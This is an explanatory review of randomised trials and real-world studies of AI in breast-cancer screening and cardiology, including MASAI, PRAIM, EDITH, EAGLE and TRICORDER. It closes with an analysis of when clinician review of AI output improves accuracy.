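Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked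 suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group had a single reader. This accounts for the trial's reduction in work. If 90 mammograms in every 100 are read once and 10 are read twice, radiologists do 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%.

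The radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with far fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that their detection rate in the full trial was 1.29 times that of the other group (95% CI 1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false positives. The evidence for higher detection was weaker at an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, when the ratio was 1.2 and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review.

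The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which took two more years to count. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the result.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
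| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Each group had about 53,000 women, so about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group had interval cancers. The sensitivities cannot be compared with the 54.1% for Google's system, because Kelly and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening round.

MASAI tested the sorting of mammograms and the marks on the images together, so it cannot show which of them helped readers find the extra cancers. The marks may have drawn attention to subtle changes, or a score of 10 may have made both readers more careful. A service that adopted only the sorting might not get the same results.

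### Non-inferiority and the 12% reduction

MASAI did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, but some reports presented it as proof because 82 is 12% less than 93. For example, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the technology "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following". Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also describes the 12% as a reduction achieved by AI.

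MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a 20% margin. For the AI-supported method to pass, the researchers had to show with reasonable confidence that the AI group's interval cancer rate was less than 1.20 times the control group's. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so the method passed.

The same confidence interval shows that the 12% reduction is uncertain. The control group had 93 interval cancers, and the confidence interval is consistent with about 60 to 110 in the AI group. If the software made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

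Gommers and colleagues also report that the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89), larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48), or of a type other than the slow-growing luminal A (43 versus 59). They present these counts as descriptive. Even the largest difference, in cancers other than luminal A, would arise by chance about one time in nine, so it is better treated as a reason for further study than as a finding.

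Non-inferiority is still valuable for a service short of radiologists, because the service can cut readings by 44% without a large rise in missed cancers. How large a rise is acceptable is a value judgment. A 20% increase on the control group's rate would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

The result also comes from one country and one AI system. Evidence from elsewhere is encouraging but not directly comparable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a prospective study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recall did not change significantly. The review calculates an average effect across AI-STREAM, MASAI and a third trial but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different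 questions.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. On stored Norwegian mammograms, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening scored 10 with version 1.7, compared with 93.5% with version 2.1. The share of interval cancers scoring 10 stayed at about 45%, so an upgrade may improve the sorting without reducing interval cancers.

### Routine use in Germany and Denmark

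In Germany, 119 radiologists used a different AI system, Vara MG, in their ordinary screening work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on this study, called PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if it scored them as very unlikely to show cancer. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear but the software had scored it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

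Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after these alerts had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the study. Without the alert, at least one radiologist would have cleared each of the 204 mammograms, although the other radiologist might still have caught some of the cancers.

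PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and a mammogram counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. The software scored every mammogram in the background, so the researchers could compare the groups. It classed 59.4% of the mammograms in the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% in the control group. Radiologists had evidently used the AI viewer more often for easy mammograms, which would make the AI group's detection rate look lower than it should.

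To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each mammogram was to be in the AI group, given its readers and the software's score. They weighted the mammograms so that the two groups matched on these factors.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
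| Women recalled, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In the study's main result, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI without recalling more women. Before weighting, they found only about 8% more and recalled 16% more women. Some weighting was clearly necessary, but it accounts for much of the reported benefit, so the reliability of the conclusion depends on how accurate the weighting was.

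Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction by adding the women's age and breast density to the calculation, which made no difference. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. However, the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the reported gain is possible. If a radiologist noticed something in an image that the software's score did not reflect, and this affected the choice of viewer, the correction cannot account for it. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software. PRAIM is good evidence that the software works across many sites and five makes of mammography equipment, but weaker evidence than MASAI that it caused the extra detections.

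In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after a screening service introduced AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, or nearly 8 fewer unnecessary recalls per 1,000 women, and the reading workload fell by a third. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes over the same period, such as new staff or equipment. Still, the combined improvement is notable because higher detection usually comes with more false positives.

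### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers benefits women only if some of those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Her doctors will usually believe they have helped her, because nobody can tell which cancers are harmless.

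The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, because some cases never become invasive. Most of the extra cancers found with AI in PRAIM were of the kinds least likely to kill. After weighting, detection of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Among the invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found about 30% more of the slowest-growing grade and about 29% fewer of the fastest-growing.

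The evidence from MASAI is more reassuring. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that, at the interim analysis, radiologists had found 60 in situ and 184 invasive cancers with AI, compared with 38 and 165 without it. Of the 41 extra cancers, 22 were in situ. In the full trial, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but a small invasive cancer can also be harmless, particularly in an older woman who is likely to die of something else first.

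The trial's published rates imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had roughly 76 fewer interval cancers over the next two years, but it had about 11 fewer. The other 65 or so would have come to light later or not at all. The next screening round could help to show which, because the control group should catch up in the number of cancers found if the extra ones were simply found early.

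Sensitivity in MASAI was the number of cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so any extra cancer found at screening raises the figure, even a harmless one. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra detections alone.

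Deaths from breast cancer would be the best measure of benefit, but MASAI has no mortality results. Few women in any screening trial die of the disease, and those deaths may come many years after the mammogram. Researchers use interval cancers as an earlier measure because these cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

Researchers have also run randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy, where the software analyses the live video and marks growths that the doctor might overlook. *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Removing an adenoma can prevent cancer, but most adenomas never become malignant, so a higher detection rate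 does not necessarily mean fewer cancers. A better rate with the software also does not show how well the same doctor would perform without it.

### The EDITH trial in the UK

A larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), should settle some of these questions. It is planned to include 660,000 women at about 30 NHS screening centres. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in 2025 that testing was due to start that April, but recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. Other centres are due to join over the following months.

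ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's entry in a public registry, sets out three arms:

| Arm | Who reads the mammogram |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, followed by the software |
| AI triage | The software first, then one human reader if the score is low or two if it is high |

In both AI arms, disagreements about recall go to human arbitration. The triage arm also sends any mammogram with a very high AI score to arbitration, even if the human readers see nothing wrong. The researchers randomise clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day is in the same arm. Each centre uses one AI system, assigned at random. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that the researchers have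 tested four systems in preparation. The results should therefore depend less on a single product than MASAI's do.

The two main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful improvement, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also measure workload, costs, the size and grade of the cancers, and differences by age, ethnicity and breast density. Women whose mammograms the software cannot read, for example because of implants, will have two human readers but still count towards the AI arm. The results will therefore represent a whole screening service better than the Grampian results, which left such women out.

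EDITH's first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known, so it may show more detection without showing whether women benefit. Data on interval cancers will follow after at least three years. If these cancers are as common as in the study by Kelly and colleagues, each arm will have about 640, roughly seven times as many as MASAI's control group. EDITH could therefore estimate AI's effect on interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI, although randomising by clinic day and using several AI systems make the exact precision hard to predict.

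Women receive a link to information about the trial with their screening invitation and can opt out. They do not learn which arm they are in. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns that AI may lead to more recalls. It also describes a short starting phase at each centre, when two people read every mammogram and may also see the AI result, so that staff can get used to the software and check that it works as expected.

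### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A person reads every mammogram in MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH. These studies test software that sets how many people read a mammogram, replaces one of them or prompts them to look again. MASAI showed that radiologists using such software can do as well as two radiologists without AI, but it did not test whether the software could clear a mammogram by itself.

The remaining radiologist matters most for mammograms with low scores. In the Norwegian comparison, version 1.7 of Transpara scored nearly 13% of the cancers found at screening between 1 and 9. In MASAI, one radiologist read the mammograms with these scores and could still find the cancer. A service that left them all unread would miss those cancers, so a plan to leave some mammograms unread would need a much lower cut-off.

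PRAIM gives an estimate of how many cancers might be missed with a lower cut-off. The software tagged 154,891 mammograms in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer, or about one in 95. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This looks beneficial for most women, but the 20 with cancer would have received a normal result.

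A Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations reached a similar estimate. Yao and Chae (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Both estimates count only cancers that radiologists found. They also assume that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they do now, although the much higher proportion of cancers might make them more alert or more inclined to recall patients.

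Two prospective studies come closer to a real test. In ScreenTrustCAD, in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI result, and the software acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent a mammogram to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, against 250 for two radiologists. AI as the only initial reader would have found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (95% CI 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. Radiologists would still have discussed every mammogram the software flagged, but they would not have read the others.

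The other study, AITIC, tested this kind of triage directly in Córdoba, Spain. Under its AI strategy, radiologists read only the examinations that the software had scored as intermediate or high risk, about a third of the total. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this strategy found 15% more cancers than standard double reading but led to nearly 15% more recalls. The proportion of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

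However, no woman in AITIC depended on the software alone. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, an account by the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that all 31,301 women's examinations also went through standard double reading. This protected the women and let the researchers see which cancers the software would have missed. Low-risk mammograms were therefore still read by people, and the researchers only calculated what would have happened if they had not been.

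No published prospective study seems to have left women's low-risk mammograms unread. According to DenseBreast-info, a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it. Leaving low-risk mammograms unread could also make software errors harder to notice. The outdated threshold in the study by Kelly and colleagues made the software flag too many women, which is easy to notice. If an outdated threshold instead made it flag too few, and nobody read the rest, the first sign might be a rise in interval cancers months or years later.

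## Trials and case reports in cardiology

Cardiac AI often looks for disease in an ECG that a doctor ordered for another reason, such as a coming operation, so its alert may reach a doctor who is busy with a different problem. In breast screening, by contrast, the software's output goes to someone who is already looking for cancer and is ready to act on it. Several randomised trials have measured what doctors do with cardiac AI alerts, and a few have measured whether patients do better.

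### The first randomised trials

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), an early trial, tested AI on a routine measurement, the ejection fraction. It randomly assigned each of 3,495 stored echocardiograms to a sonographer or an AI system to trace the left ventricle and calculate the ejection fraction. A cardiologist then reviewed the tracing, without knowing whether a sonographer or the AI had made it, and could correct it before giving the final figure. The cardiologists changed the result by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the AI's cases and 27.2% of the sonographers'. They also spent slightly less time on the AI's cases.

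The blinded cardiologists correctly guessed whether AI or a sonographer had made the tracing in only 32% of cases, so trust or distrust of AI probably doesn't explain the result. However, fewer corrections to the AI's figures do not prove that those figures were more accurate, because people tend to stay close to the first figure they see. In the AI group, the final figure differed by an average of 2.8 points from the AI's and 6.3 points from the one in the patient's original report. In the sonographer group, the final figure differed from the original report's by 7.2 points. The final reading was therefore a little closer to an independent one when AI made the tracing, which is better evidence of accuracy than the number of corrections.

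No patient's care changed, because the scans were old and doctors had already acted on the original reports. In their paper, He and colleagues called for studies at several centres and noted that their trial was too small to assess long-term outcomes. Other trials, some earlier, have instead tested AI alerts that prompt the doctor to order a scan.

EAGLE, which Yao and colleagues published in 2021, was the first large trial of this kind. It covered 22,641 adults at Mayo Clinic practices in the United States who had a routine ECG and no known heart failure. The software used the ECG to estimate whether the patient had a low ejection fraction (50% or less). The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams to receive the results or work as usual. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received an email suggesting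 an echocardiogram after a positive result. Clinicians still decided whether to order one, but they received further emails if they neither ordered it nor gave a reason.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises EAGLE's main results. Clinicians newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients with the alerts and 1.6% without them, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Among patients with a positive result, 49.6% had an echocardiogram when the clinician saw the alert and 38.1% when the clinician did not.

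EAGLE did not show whether the extra diagnoses helped patients. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* later used its results in a model that projects patients' lifetime costs and health, so any long-term benefit in that analysis is calculated rather than observed. Other researchers have since tested similar alerts in Taiwanese hospital wards and Nigerian maternity clinics.

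A Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues (2024) used death as its main outcome. The software estimated the patient's risk of dying from the ECG and sent the doctor a warning if the risk was high. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports that the trial included 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without. Most of the reduction was among patients the software had classed as high risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.90).

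A fall of 0.7 percentage points means about one death fewer for every 140 patients, which would be a large benefit from a test that hospitals already perform. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.3 points if the two groups were about the same size. A warning that a patient may die doesn't identify a disease to treat, so the doctor has to work out what is wrong. Another hospital needs to repeat the trial, preferably while recording which treatments the warnings prompted. Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths in their trial, but this does not refute the earlier result, because their alerts were for a low ejection fraction and they followed patients for only 30 days.

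### From alert to outcome

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it, orders the next test and starts a treatment that works. Tsai and colleagues recorded enough of these steps to trace what happened after an alert. Their trial included 13,631 inpatients in Taiwan whose doctors were not cardiologists. The software analysed every patient's ECG for signs of a low ejection fraction, but only doctors of patients in the intervention group saw an on-screen alert. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors were shown the alert with flagged patients whose doctors were not.

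| | Doctor saw the alert | Doctor did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged by the software | 629 | 583 |
| Cardiologist consulted | 184 (29%) | 137 (23%) |
| Echocardiogram performed | 231 (37%) | 248 (43%) |
| Low ejection fraction found | 79 | 50 |
| Share of echocardiograms that found it | 34% | 20% |

Most of the patients whose doctors received an alert (398 of 629) had no echocardiogram within the 30 days. Some doctors may have overlooked or distrusted the alert, but others may have had good reasons, such as a recent normal scan or a patient too ill to benefit. The trial did not record the reasons, so it cannot show how many of these decisions were mistakes.

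A simple calculation shows how much this step matters. In earlier tests, the software had a sensitivity of 72.4%. If doctors chose at random which flagged patients to scan,

share of patients with the disease whom alerts lead to a diagnosis = sensitivity × share of flagged patients scanned = 0.724 × 0.37 ≈ 27%

Perfect sensitivity would raise this to only 37%, while scanning every flagged patient would raise it to 72%. Doctors don't choose whom to scan at random, and scanning everyone flagged would cost more. But once software is reasonably accurate, a hospital may gain more by improving its response to alerts than by buying a better model.

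The alerts helped doctors choose whom to scan. Doctors who received them ordered slightly fewer echocardiograms for flagged patients than doctors who didn't, but found more disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted closer assessment and more consultations with cardiologists. Consultations cannot fully explain the higher yield, because it also rose among patients whom no cardiologist had seen. In EAGLE, however, the extra diagnoses came mainly from extra scans. Clinicians who received alerts diagnosed 19.5% of flagged patients, compared with 14.5% for those who didn't. In both groups, that works out to just under 40% of the patients scanned.

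Doctors in the Taiwanese trial diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 104 patients with the alerts and 71 without them. The published subgroups show that 18 patients in each group had a severely low value of 30% or less, so all 33 extra diagnoses were in the range from 31% to 50%. These patients may still benefit from treatment, but Tsai and colleagues do not report how many received it, so the trial does not show whether the extra diagnoses improved their outcomes.

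The researchers originally registered a trial of 84,000 patients at several centres, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less as the main outcome. They later raised the limit to 50%, shortened the follow-up from 90 days to 30 and reduced the trial to one hospital. They updated the public register in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment had ended. They disclose these changes and give clinical reasons, but changing the main outcome so late weakens the result.

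In *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) combined this trial with EAGLE and the Nigerian trial. They estimate that AI-ECG screening increases new diagnoses by 36% (95% CI 12% to 64%), or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. They rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in their table. The low rating is easier to defend because the trials used different definitions and follow-up periods, and the doctors knew which patients had AI results.

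The Nigerian trial fits especially poorly with the others. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, a review, reports that an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of heart muscle disease related to pregnancy. But Ahmed and colleagues note that every woman in the AI group had an echocardiogram under the trial's rules. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore have come from scanning everyone, and the trial provides little evidence of how doctors respond to an alert when the decision is theirs.

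There are fewer steps between detection and treatment for a heart attack, because the hospital already has a team and an effective treatment ready. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* found 11 prospective trials of AI-ECG and presents one of them, ARISE, as a successful use in practice. ARISE was a randomised trial of AI-assisted triage for heart attacks with ST elevation, the classic sign on the ECG. It tested the software during patients' care, whereas the comparisons of Queen of Hearts with clinicians used old tracings. Because ARISE covered patients with the classic sign, it does not show how much AI helps patients whose blocked arteries doctors most often miss.

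### The AI stethoscope in general practice

The TRICORDER trial in the UK tested an accurate device that depended on doctors remembering to use it. The device records heart sounds and a single-lead ECG for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then give yes-or-no results for a weak heart, valve disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The practices had about 1.5 million registered patients. The trial's protocol, published under the same main title, let clinicians decide when to use the device.

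After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate was 0.94 times as high (95% CI 0.86 to 1.02), so any real increase was probably no more than about 2%. The proportion of diagnoses made in hospital did not change either, although earlier diagnosis in the community was one of the main reasons for introducing the device.

Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an Imperial College London news article, reports that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses and three times as many detections of irregular heart rhythms as patients not examined with it. Imperial attributes the lack of an overall effect mainly to low use of the device.

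Low use is part of the explanation. The 972 clinicians who used the stethoscope recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each, or about one a month. Even if every examination was of a different person, they examined fewer than 2% of the patients registered at those practices. If these had been typical patients, doubling the number of diagnoses among them would have raised the total by less than 2%, too little for the trial to detect.

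But the patients examined with the device were probably not typical. Doctors listen to the hearts of patients who are breathless or have a racing pulse, and such patients are more likely to have heart disease whichever stethoscope the doctor uses. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 of them would be diagnosed with heart failure within a year anyway, compared with 2 in every 1,000 other patients. A useless device would then appear to increase diagnoses tenfold. Kelshiker and colleagues describe the association as independent, which implies that they adjusted for other recorded factors, but no adjustment can fully account for a doctor's unrecorded suspicion. The higher rate among patients examined with the device therefore justifies testing it again but does not measure its benefit.

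Kelshiker told Imperial that use of the device fell over time in some practices because it "added extra steps to routine care" and did not work well with the electronic record systems. A doctor had to fetch the device, make the recording and deal with the result separately, and the training had not removed this work. Telling doctors to use it more would probably fail for the same reason. The practices and the manufacturer are better placed than an individual doctor to connect the device to the patient's record.

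An English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation produced a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues used a machine-learning model to identify high-risk patients in six general practices and offer them further tests. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that 5.63% of the high-risk patients in the screening group received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related disorder, compared with 4.93% in usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.486). The figure was 9.41% among those who had the tests, but people who accept a test may differ from those who decline it, so only a comparison of everyone in the two groups is fair. The review counts this trial among its evidence that AI consistently improves diagnosis, but the randomised comparison does not support that.

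### A heart transplant after an AI alert

In February 2025, Louie Quiros, a 45-year-old caregiver and security guard, went to an emergency department in New York after four days of increasing breathlessness. His chest X-ray was normal, but his ECG was abnormal and a blood test showed a mildly raised marker of heart damage. He had recently breathed wildfire smoke in California. The doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home.

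The hospital was taking part in a trial of EchoNext, a model that looks for structural heart disease in ordinary ECGs. The software classed Quiros as high risk, and the research team called him back a week later for an echocardiogram. His ejection fraction was just 10%, according to The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance* reports that doctors then found a rare genetic variant that can cause sudden death, that drug treatment failed to stop his decline, and that he had a successful heart transplant six months after the diagnosis. The developers published the case in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

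In *AI will beat your doctor*, the physician Vinay Prasad objects that ordinary good care would have found the problem. In his view, a 45-year-old smoker with breathlessness, an abnormal ECG and a raised heart marker needs a full cardiac examination, including an echocardiogram. He also criticises the report for omitting the marker's name and exact level, which would help readers judge how serious the warning was. He believes AI already surpasses many doctors and is glad that it caught this error, but he denies that the case shows AI doing what good doctors cannot.

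Two cardiologists quoted in the New York Times story partly anticipate this dispute. Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, says that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echocardiogram, but that a busy emergency department can easily miss the need for one. Pierre Elias, who led EchoNext's development, says many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning every such patient would "probably bankrupt healthcare". Elias is correct, but his point does not answer Prasad, who wants a scan because of the whole combination of findings, not just the ECG.

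Prasad is probably right that the case does not show superhuman diagnosis. The case still matters to patients, because a safety check is useful even when it catches only errors that a careful doctor would have avoided. The relevant comparison for an emergency department is with the care its patients actually receive. A single case cannot show how often the software catches such errors or how many unnecessary scans it causes.

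This case shows that an alert from an ordinary ECG can lead to diagnosis and treatment for a patient whom doctors had sent home. It does not show that the alert saved his life, since he might have returned as his breathing worsened and received the same diagnosis. The hospital system analyses nearly 500,000 ECGs a year with EchoNext, and EchoNext's developers naturally chose a striking success to publish. An equally detailed report could describe a healthy person who worried for weeks after a false alarm. Elias also founded the company that sells EchoNext, and NewYork-Presbyterian has invested in it, which is another reason to want independent evidence.

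The software analysed Quiros's ECG automatically, and a research team contacted him. EchoNext is now available free through OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors, but a doctor has to submit the ECG. A doctor who believes that a patient has asthma has little reason to submit one, so this version might have missed Quiros. TRICORDER suggests that even doctors who have a tool available will often not use it.

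Randomised trials should provide better evidence. Veeva's trial registration *Harnessing ECG Artificial Intelligence for Rapid Treatment and Accurate Interpretation* describes HEART-AI, in which clinicians will see EchoNext scores for randomly chosen patients. The researchers want to learn whether the scores help doctors decide who needs a scan first and whether they shorten the time to diagnosis. ColumbiaDoctors reports that EchoNext's developers planned their own randomised trial for 2026.

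### How the evidence compares with breast screening

The evidence that AI improves detection is stronger in breast screening than in cardiology. The MASAI breast screening trial alone included almost three times as many people as the three AI-ECG trials that Ahmed and colleagues combined, and its researchers followed the women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. The AI-ECG trials did not count missed disease in this way, because patients usually had no echocardiogram if neither the software nor the doctor suspected a weak heart. These trials can show that alerts lead to more diagnoses, but not what proportion of all cases doctors found.

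Breast screening also has a more dependable way to act on the software's results. In MASAI, the AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, and nobody had to remember to open a separate program. Radiologists in PRAIM often rejected the software's safety-net alerts, but they had to look at the image and decide. Women who were recalled had further tests in an established service, whereas an AI-ECG alert may reach a surgeon or family doctor who has to arrange everything that follows.

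Cardiology has a randomised trial in which fewer patients died when their doctors received AI warnings, whereas MASAI, the breast-screening trial, has no mortality results. But the cardiac result comes from one trial of one model, which warned doctors about the risk of death. It does not show that EchoNext, an AI stethoscope or an alert for a low ejection fraction would also reduce deaths, because each identifies different patients and depends on different treatment.

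## Experiments on clinicians who check AI output

In nearly every programme described so far, a clinician reviews the software's output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals hope that each will catch the other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on this. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) gives the name "fundamental theorem of informatics" to the belief that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. It cites complex medical reasoning tasks on which AI systems have outperformed people who had access to them.

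### When a check improves accuracy

Suppose the software is right with probability a, and a clinician reviews every case and can override it. Let r be the share of the software's errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly changes. Then

Final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)r

Without the clinician, accuracy is simply a. The check therefore improves accuracy only if

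(1 − a)r > aw, which is the same as w < r(1 − a)/a

If software is right in 90% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors, and a clinician who corrects half of them fixes 50. The check improves accuracy only if the clinician wrongly changes fewer than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or about 5.6%. If the software is right in 97% of cases, the same clinician corrects 15 of 30 errors, so the check helps only if the clinician wrongly changes fewer than 15 of the 970 correct outputs, or about 1.5%. If the clinician wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, the check produces a net gain of 23 correct answers per 1,000 cases with the first system and a net loss of 14 with the second.

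This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they are not. In PRAIM, for example, radiologists recalled 1,905 of the 154,891 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. If the tag counts as a decision not to recall, the radiologists corrected 20 errors and spoiled 1,885 correct outputs. They spoiled only 1.2% of the correct outputs, but accuracy still fell. Most people would nevertheless hesitate to give up the check, because an unnecessary recall usually means a few anxious days and a missed cancer can mean death. If correcting one error is worth k times the harm of spoiling one correct output, the condition becomes

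k(1 − a)r > aw

In PRAIM, the check is worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies about 94 unnecessary recalls. The value of k also depends on the kind of error, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for cases the software flags and cases it clears.

### Combinations of people and AI

The broadest evidence on whether adding a person improves an AI system's performance comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports results in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

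| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% CI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Giving people an AI system usually improves their performance (first row), which is why so many studies report that AI assistance works. When the system was already better than the person, adding the person made the results worse on average (last row). In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision.

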